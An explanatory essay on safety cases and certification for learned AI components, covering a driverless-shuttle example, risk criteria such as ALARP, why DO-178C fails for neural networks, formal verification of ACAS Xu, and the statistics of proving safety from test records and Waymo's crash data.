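# Deploying AI systems when no accepted safety case can be built

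## What is a safety case, and what does it mean that none can be built?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, petrochemical plants and military equipment, usually so that a regulator can read the argument before the system starts operating. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that assurance had until then mostly meant following design rules, which critics said gave a company little reason to think through how its own plant might kill someone.

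Sometimes a system is ready for use before anyone can write such an argument for it, and AI has made this common. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. For many learned components, and for frontier models (the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), nobody has yet produced a safety case that a regulator or independent reviewer accepts. Some of these systems are in daily use anyway. How reasonable that is depends a good deal on what is missing from the safety argument.

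### The parts, and a shuttle

Every safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a stated use. The claim must be about an outcome ("this system is safe enough"), which Buhl and colleagues distinguish from a claim about the product ("the design meets the standard") or the process ("we tested it with the best methods"). The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence supports the smallest ones. The case holds only under the conditions specified in the stated use. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

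An imaginary driverless electric shuttle carries seated, belted passengers around a campus on one fixed route, in daylight, at no more than 20 km/h. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. When the detector reports someone in the way, a short conventional program applies the brakes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for vehicles of this kind. The European Commission amended it in March 2026, but the figures below come from the 2022 text.

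The top claim is that the shuttle, on this route and in these conditions, poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service, and suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Three smaller claims would carry most of the weight:

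- The brakes stop the shuttle in time once they get the signal. At 20 km/h the Commission expects a vehicle like this one to avoid anybody who enters its lane with more than 0.71 seconds to spare, which is about four metres of road. An engineer with a test track can measure that.
- The program signals the brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the path. Somebody wrote this rule down, so somebody else can read it and test it.
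- The detector reports the pedestrian, in the right place and early enough.

The difficulty is all in the last claim, that the detector misses pedestrians rarely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person an hour steps in front of the shuttle and one miss in ten is fatal. Deaths per hour are then 1 × 0.1 × the miss rate, so to keep them at 10⁻⁷ the detector may miss at most one person in a million. To argue that it meets this limit, the maker must also claim that it did so in testing and that the pedestrians in the test fairly represent those on the route.

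No adequate evidence can be found for this claim about representativeness. The maker can photograph people with umbrellas, people pushing prams, children half hidden by bins, and people against a low sun. But it can't show that the list is complete, because training produces no specification from which an engineer could work out what makes this particular network fail. The European Commission names missed detection as a hazard and requires the maker to generate test scenarios beyond the official list. It gives principles for doing so, but the maker still has to argue that it has thought of enough scenarios.

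*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, explains why a gap at this level is so damaging. The upper steps of a safety case should be deductive, and only the bottom claims, which rest directly on evidence, should depend on generalising from test results. If that generalisation fails, the case fails even if the logic above it is valid.

Some researchers have built safety cases of limited scope for machine learning components. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, following a University of York method that produces 34 items of evidence. SMIRK brakes only in a simulator, under deliberately minimal conditions, yet the case was still large. The team also found that simulated training images are a particularly weak source of negative examples,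 which are images without pedestrians. The team itself judged the evidence sufficient, under standards that leave each maker to argue this for itself. They cite earlier work by Willers and colleagues, who considered it an open question how to conclude that a case sufficiently covers a given concern, and who stressed that accuracy scores cannot settle whether a system is safe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) covers only the detector's ability to classify what it sees, and leaves the claims about location, timing and tracking undeveloped.

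### Who accepts a case, and against what

Buhl and colleagues describe three roles: a developer who writes the safety case, a reviewer who looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker who approves or rejects it. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. Inside a company, the decision-maker may be the board, which is a weaker check because the board also wants to release the product.

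Deciding whether a system is safe enough requires a risk acceptance criterion, which is a level of risk or a test of reasonableness that the system must meet. The simpler kind is a fixed limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, it proposes a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE insists that these are guidelines, and admits that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite" because most British industries keep risks far below them.

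The Commission's 10⁻⁷ is a similar limit, but it counts deaths per hour of driving rather than the risk to any one person. A shuttle that ran 3,000 hours a year would meet it with one death in about 3,300 years of service. Not everyone is satisfied with that limit. The European Transport Safety Council wants automated vehicles to beat today's accident record, not just match it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's first global rules for driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, rely on a safety case and avoid a single fixed performance figure. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

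The other common criterion is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 English judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may skip the precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear-cut examples. Spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no formula for the cases in between. HSE uses both criteria together, setting an upper limit on risk and applying ALARP below it.

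Under ALARP, the shuttle's maker can justify some precautions without knowing the detector's miss rate. Halving the speed, for example, costs little and is worth doing. Inspectors usually don't weigh risk against cost either, and instead compare what a company does with established good practice. But a new technology may have no good practice to compare with, and HSE then expects the risk to be weighed against the cost of reducing it, from first principles. Common sense will settle the easy cases, but to claim that an expensive precaution's cost is out of proportion, the maker has to know roughly how big the risk is. It needs the same knowledge to show that the risk is under the ceiling, so the missing evidence is a problem under either criterion.

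### Ways of not having a case

"There is no safety case" can describe quite different situations, and the remedy depends on which it is.

There may be no assurance method, meaning no agreed procedure for producing and judging the evidence. The shuttle's detector has this problem, and according to Buhl and colleagues, so do the more dangerous frontier models to come. As of 2024, a developer could use fairly established methods to argue that a model was too weak to do catastrophic harm, but had no well-established way to support the arguments it would need once that stopped being true. More test data does not fix this by itself, because nobody has agreed what the data would prove. Fixing it takes research, and reviewers must then be persuaded by that research.

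In other cases, the method exists but the evidence falls short. If the maker measured the shuttle's stopping distance only on dry tarmac, everyone knows the remedy is to test it on wet tarmac, which will take a few mornings.

Or the maker submitted a case and the reviewer rejected it. HSE can reject a safety case, ask for a different option or stop the work. Either of the problems just described could be the reason, but a regulator can also reject a case whose evidence is perfectly good, for instance because a safer design was available at a cost that was not grossly disproportionate. A rejection therefore tells an outsider rather little until the regulator gives its reasons. (Acceptance can mislead as well. Safety engineers have the phrase "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI cases could go that way.)

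None of this is evidence that a system is dangerous. By contrast, officials knew what the chemical 2-naphthylamine did to people when Britain banned it in 1967. It is a potent carcinogen that passes easily into the air, and HSE gives it as one of the few cases where nobody could find a control measure to trust. Officials have no such knowledge of harm from the shuttle, which may well be safer than any human driver. A regulator can still have grounds to act, because the Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case that HSE cites, that "risk" in the main British safety statute means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger.

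The opposite mistake, treating a model as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none, is at least as common. Feakins and colleagues complain that writing on frontier safety cases tends to make it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

Buhl and colleagues allow that a developer could in theory have good grounds for confidence and be unable to write them down, but they find this hard to imagine in practice. This seems right for a company that wants strangers to bear the risk, because people outside the company can't check grounds that nobody can write down.

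### What happens when nobody has shown anything

Under a licensing regime, the shuttle stays in its depot if no one has shown it to be either safe or dangerous. Because the maker has the burden of proof, the uncertainty stops it from running the shuttle and leaves people without a bus they would have liked. That is a real loss if the shuttle is in fact safe. HSE says that governments normally reserve licensing for activities that could put large numbers of people at high risk, such as making explosives or running nuclear installations. But Britain also began to license outdoor adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. It did so because the public wanted it, although the historical death rate was low.

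Under a regime that acts only after harm, the shuttle goes out on Monday. The missing safety case has no legal effect until the shuttle hits somebody, and the argument is then about negligence. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator could use a safety case at that point to judge whether the developer had been careless. Under this regime, pedestrians bear the risk that comes from the uncertainty. This is tolerable where accidents are small, traceable to their cause and possible to compensate. It is poorly suited to the catastrophes that frontier developers' own safety frameworks address, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with tens of thousands of deaths. Damages would not undo that harm, and the company might not survive to pay them.

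Under ordinary British workplace law, most employers don't need permission to start work, but the Edwards judgment requires them to show that any precaution they left out would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. When safety is checked and who has the burden of proof are therefore separate choices, and a government could put that burden on AI developers without licensing their models.

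Regulators and developers who face a system without an accepted safety case have six responses open to them, and they often combine several:

- Refuse, and keep the system out of use until somebody produces an adequate case.
- Exempt it, by granting formal permission (a waiver) to operate without meeting the requirement.
- Limit the use, by shrinking the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system may run, until an argument that people already accept covers what is left.
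- Rely on a backup, such as a simple laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object, whatever the neural network makes of it.
- Release in stages, starting with little exposure and adding more only if the results of each step allow it.
- Accept the risk openly, with a named decision-maker stating that nobody has shown the system to be safe and that it will go into use regardless.

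## Why can existing methods not certify learned components?

The shuttle's maker could try to certify its pedestrian detector under DO-178C, the 2011 standard that aircraft makers follow to certify their software. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept it, and few software standards are stricter. But a neural network easily passes one of its most demanding tests, whether or not the network has been trained.

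### What DO-178C requires

Engineers first assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. At higher levels, the applicant has to show more, and someone other than the developer has to check more of it.

The engineers must then connect the software's purpose to its behavior. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes four layers at level A: requirements for the whole system, high-level requirements for the software, low-level requirements, and source code. Engineers must trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

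Engineers write the tests from the requirements too, without looking at the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some of it never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program does something nobody asked for.

The level determines how finely the engineers must measure. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision in the program both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the shuttle's braking program contains the rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the path and within stopping distance". Three tests are enough for level A: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. This is a good check on a rule that a person wrote, because everything the program can do is in its branches.

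### Full coverage of an untrained network

Branches in the code determine almost none of a neural network's behavior. The program that runs the detector multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces any negative total with zero, and does the same again for the next layer. There may be millions of weights, but the program is a short loop that carries out the same instructions on every picture.

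Suppose an engineer runs the detector on one photograph of an empty lawn and measures the coverage. The loop runs from start to finish, so every statement runs. The only decision that depends on the picture is whether a total is negative. The picture produces thousands of totals, some negative and some not, so that decision goes both ways. It contains a single condition, so level A's extra requirement adds nothing. Coverage is therefore 100%, even though the detector has not been tested on a picture of a pedestrian.

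Now the engineer replaces all the weights with random numbers. The program is the same, so coverage is still 100%, but the detector is useless.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a case in which one randomly picked input covered all of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, adds that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Counting neurons instead of lines of code therefore doesn't make coverage a useful measure.

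Traceability fails more obviously. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace weights to the functions they serve, because a training algorithm sets the weights and people can't read them. Classifying the weights as data doesn't help, because DO-178C requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from a data file that changes what a program does. Engineers can do that for a small configuration table, but doing it for the weights would mean verifying the network, which is the original problem.

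Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They treat the trained network as a low-level requirement and have programmers write code that implements it, so the code traces fully to the network. Engineers can't trace the network to any higher-level requirement, but they don't have to, because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. This is a legitimate use of the standard. However, it works because DO-178C requires less at level D, and it doesn't add to what engineers know about the network.

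### The missing specification

Engineers cannot simply write the missing requirements for a pedestrian detector. The top-level requirement, "detect every pedestrian within 30 metres, in daylight", is easy to write. Under DO-178C, engineers then break this into smaller requirements until a programmer can turn each one into code. For the detector, the smaller requirements would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

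Engineers train a detector when they cannot specify the rule it should follow; if they could, they would program the rule directly. For example, people recognise a man in a wheelchair under a rain poncho but cannot give the rule they used. A certification method that begins with a specification is therefore bound to fail for such components. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a milder claim, warning other authorities that the behaviour of these systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements.

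Labelled pictures substitute for written requirements. Each label gives the right answer for one picture, and the network must generalise to all others. In a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera systems for spotting other aircraft, an aircraft-detection network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the training pictures showed a Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Engineers can write a requirement about traffic cones after seeing this error, but they cannot list everything that is not a helicopter.

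A common explanation blames randomness instead. Zietsman says that aviation's requirements break down because AI is non-deterministic, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group for AI in aviation, also attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. For the detector, this is misleading. Once training is over and the weights are frozen, the same picture gets the same answer every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. (Chatbots do usually pick their words partly at random, which makes tests harder to repeat. A developer can largely switch this off, and will still have no specification.)

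### Proofs about small networks

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a neural network without tracing its weights to anything. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results need hundreds of gigabytes. Even a table about 180 times smaller takes more than 2 GB, but a current flight management computer has only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table using much less memory.

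There are 45 of these networks. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes each as having 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the size of each network as about 13,000 parameters, compared with many billions in frontier models.

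*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each neuron outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network amounts to linear equations plus 300 either-or choices. To prove a property, an engineer gives the program the network and the opposite of the property, and the program searches for an input that satisfies both. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, tested or not.

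Checking every combination of choices separately would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reluplex avoids most of this work. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

The researchers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A proof that such a property holds is far stronger than any test result. *Vehicle* (2022) states some of the properties in plain words. For example, if the other aircraft is far away, the network should report no conflict, and if a new threat appears, it should give the safe advice regardless of what it advised a moment earlier.

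Verification also covers only the situations that the ten properties describe, so a network can satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in other situations. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* shows that a network trained to imitate the ACAS Xu table can have unsafe regions that the table does not.

Network size is another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also cite a comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, which found no tool that can both settle every question and handle large networks. Even small networks can be hard to verify. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that its exact method ran out of time on three of the ACAS Xu networks when checking a single property.

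Faster computers would help with that, but not with the specification. Engineers could state the ten properties because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They could express "the other aircraft is far away" in terms of those inputs, but nobody knows how to express "there is a pedestrian in this picture" in terms of pixels. *Vehicle* reports that most proofs about neural networks therefore concern robustness, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. For the shuttle, such a proof would show that a slightly altered photograph gets the same answer as the original, but not that the answer is correct.

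For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues go beyond ten properties and compare the network's advice with the table at every point on a grid of situations. They store a correction wherever the two differ. The program checks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there isn't one. In their best designs, the network alone matches the table at 97% or more of the points. With the corrections, the system matches it at every grid point, but the guarantee doesn't cover the values in between. For a simplified horizontal version of the system, the network and corrections together take up almost a thousand times less space than the full table.

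I see nothing wrong with this as engineering, but it depends on already having all the right answers, of which the network is only a compressed copy. The shuttle's maker has no table of right answers for every possible photograph to check its detector against.

### What aviation is putting in its place

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its *Technical Discipline* page that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a replacement called learning assurance, which grew out of its work with Daedalean and shifts scrutiny from the code to how the network learned.

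Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence that EASA expects, which uses records and statistics in place of traceability. The applicant must document how it collected and labelled its data, and show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will operate. It must test the network on independent data and quantify how well the results will carry over to new inputs. It must also show that moving the network onto the aircraft's computer did not make it worse, and that engineers and pilots can understand its outputs well enough for their purposes.

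EASA still has limited trust in this evidence. It accepts only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes levels A and B. A component whose failure could kill people normally belongs to one of those two levels, so the shuttle's detector would be excluded if it were used on an aircraft. EASA's guidance also covers only AI built for specific jobs. According to mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, an essay that quotes the guidance, artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

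None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can approve early products one at a time, under special conditions based on its guidance.

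The industry is writing its own standard, to be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee in charge, describes a scope much like EASA's. The standard covers only supervised learning that is finished before use, at level C or below, and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee has existed since 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. It planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December and still lists the document as a draft, so no regulator can have approved a product under it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the members have not agreed on what to require at levels A and B.

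The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and includes too little about the finished one. The FAA would rather see measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside its intended conditions. The complaint seems fair, since a team can follow a careful process and still produce a network that mistakes cones for helicopters. But most of those measurements come from tests, which can support only limited claims about rare failures.

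The FAA has started with a function chosen for its low risk (level D). Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules, and the FAA approved that method in writing. Approval of a finished product is a further step.

Daedalean has sought level C certification for something more ambitious, a camera system that spots other aircraft. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. In October, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Neither regulator appears to have announced such an approval since.

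### What road vehicles use

Makers of road vehicles can draw on three voluntary documents. The most general is AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021. Developers in any industry can use it for a component that finishes learning before it enters service, and the SMIRK team followed it for an emergency braking system. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's safety role to putting it into use, and provides a template for the argument at each stage. The evidence consists of safety requirements, records of the data and training, and test results.

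ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for similar evidence and fits it into the car industry's existing safety standards. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers whole products that operate without human supervision, mainly driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists the subjects the case must address, but sets no pass mark. Regulators do not approve products under any of the three standards. A manufacturer uses them to write a better safety argument, which a regulator may not accept.

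The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, is different because governments will approve vehicles under it. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. A parallel text is for countries in a separate UN agreement, and Sidley notes that each country must put it into effect through its own domestic process.

The safety case must cover the whole driving system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the parallel text, the supporting evidence includes simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and the maker must keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must examine the maker's safety management system, and that simulators and other test environments must meet their own credibility criteria.

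Under these rules, a maker can apply for approval without tracing any of its detector's weights to a requirement, which DO-178C would not allow above level D. The approving authority must still decide whether the maker has shown that the detector misses pedestrians rarely enough, with no fixed figure to compare the evidence against. How authorities will decide is unknown. UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so the first approvals are unlikely before 2027.

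## How much can testing and a clean record prove?

The shuttle's maker could run the shuttle and count the accidents without considering how the detector works. This evidence needs no specification, and the calculation is the same for a neural network as for brakes, but collecting enough of it takes a great deal of driving.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour of use, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, an assessor needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p hours. For any other confidence level 1 − α, n = ln(1/α)/p.

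Raising confidence from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, 4.6/p instead of 3/p, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as long. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. Showing that the shuttle meets its limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or 10,000 years for one shuttle running 3,000 hours a year.

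The same formula works for miles. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

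Even a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of a clean record. A fleet twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. Once somebody dies, the maker needs more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 11 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, it takes 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

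### Two papers from 1993

The formula ignores what the assessor knew beforehand, and "95% confidence" does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayes' theorem to work out what someone should believe after a clean record. The theorem revises an earlier probability using new evidence.

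An assessor who knows nothing about a system's failure rate could start by giving every possible rate the same weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the weight on a failure rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high rates count for little. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a shuttle that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of completing another 1,000. For a 99% chance of completing the next 1,000 hours, it would need 99,000 hours without failure.

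Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor who has some prior belief about the system. This assessor wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their solutions, the assessor had to give the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. A thousand hours without failure raised that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from what the assessor believed before the test.

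A developer's good track record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a team's last ten products all met the target, an assessor who began with no opinion should put the probability that the next one will meet it at 11/12. Even that figure assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

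Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from the bugs that engineers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Frontier models may not qualify, even though a developer can run huge numbers of test prompts in parallel, because somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli note that this can take much longer than producing the answer.

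Testing can support modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that never assumed safety-critical software to be better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Engineers could support that figure by running about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. For the much stricter aviation target, they quote an earlier version of DO-178C, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because nobody could estimate them with enough confidence. Applicants had to show good practice instead.

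### Extending the record a little at a time

An operator can begin with a safety claim about a short period and extend it as the system builds a record, without first proving that the system will be safe for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about airliners. Flight tests cannot support a claim about every flight a new type of airliner will make, but they may support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they help to support a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger.

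Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far each step can go. Ordinary Bayesian methods require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

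Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous design faults, but has no view on how often it would cause accidents if it did. The system runs for a year without an accident. How likely is it to run for another five years without one, at the same level of use?

The worst possibility is a fault that is rare enough to stay hidden for the first year but common enough to strike in the next five. A little calculus shows that a faulty system does most damage to the prediction if it has a 69% chance of getting through any one year. The rest is arithmetic:

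- The chance of a clean first year is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.969.
- The chance of six clean years in a row is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶ = 0.911.
- Given the clean first year, the chance of five more is 0.911 / 0.969 = 0.94.

The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident, whatever the faults might be like, compared with at least 90% before the first year.

An assessor who wants to predict a shorter period needs less initial confidence that the system has no faults. In Bishop and colleagues' results, an assessor who wants 95% confidence that the system will run without failure for a further period as long as its record must start out 82% sure that it has no faults. For a period one fifth as long as the record, 50% is enough. For a period 100 times as long, the assessor must start at about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

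A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time. If the record supports five times as much future driving as past driving, the fleet can reach six times its past total, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long to accumulate. After one clean year, the record therefore supports only another 1.45 years. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the production rate after five years cuts the supported period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

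The weak point is the initial 90% confidence. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a mass-market driverless car is free of faults. They suggest starting from confidence in a low accident rate instead, but their simple version of this works only for an early trial with a few cars. Stronger beliefs reduce the driving required, so an assessor who is already 90% sure that a fleet is 100 times safer than the target needs only 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But such a belief seems hard to justify for a learned component, because engineers have no specification to check it against.

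Even a small doubt about the starting belief can account for most of the risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as real cases of such errors.

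A clean record is most useful against errors of this size. A bad model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident, so after 500 clean flights, the passenger's risk in Strigini's example falls from one in a thousand to about seven in a million. Lowering it to one in ten million would take many more clean flights.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes enough data to test this. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most.

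Over that distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The last figure means about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off break down as follows:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Statistically clear reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% |
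| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 | 41% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 100% |
| Secondary (follows another crash) | 30 | 19 | No |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 23 | 3 | 87% |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | No |
| All others | 9 | 2 | 79% |

The numbers for head-on and secondary crashes are lower too, but the difference could be due to chance. Crashes with injuries are clearly reduced in every category Waymo lists, including those involving pedestrians (7 against an expected 93) and cyclists (9 against 65). These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock's estimate that billions of miles are needed, because that estimate applies to rare outcomes and small improvements, and a large difference shows up after far fewer miles.

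Deaths are still too rare to judge. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report them separately. Kalra and Paddock's national rate gives a rough check. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. (The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is not the right comparison for city taxis.)

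The comparison has other limits. None of the cities gets much snow, and the company cannot yet adjust for time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. On the other hand, human drivers probably report a smaller share of their crashes than the company does, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

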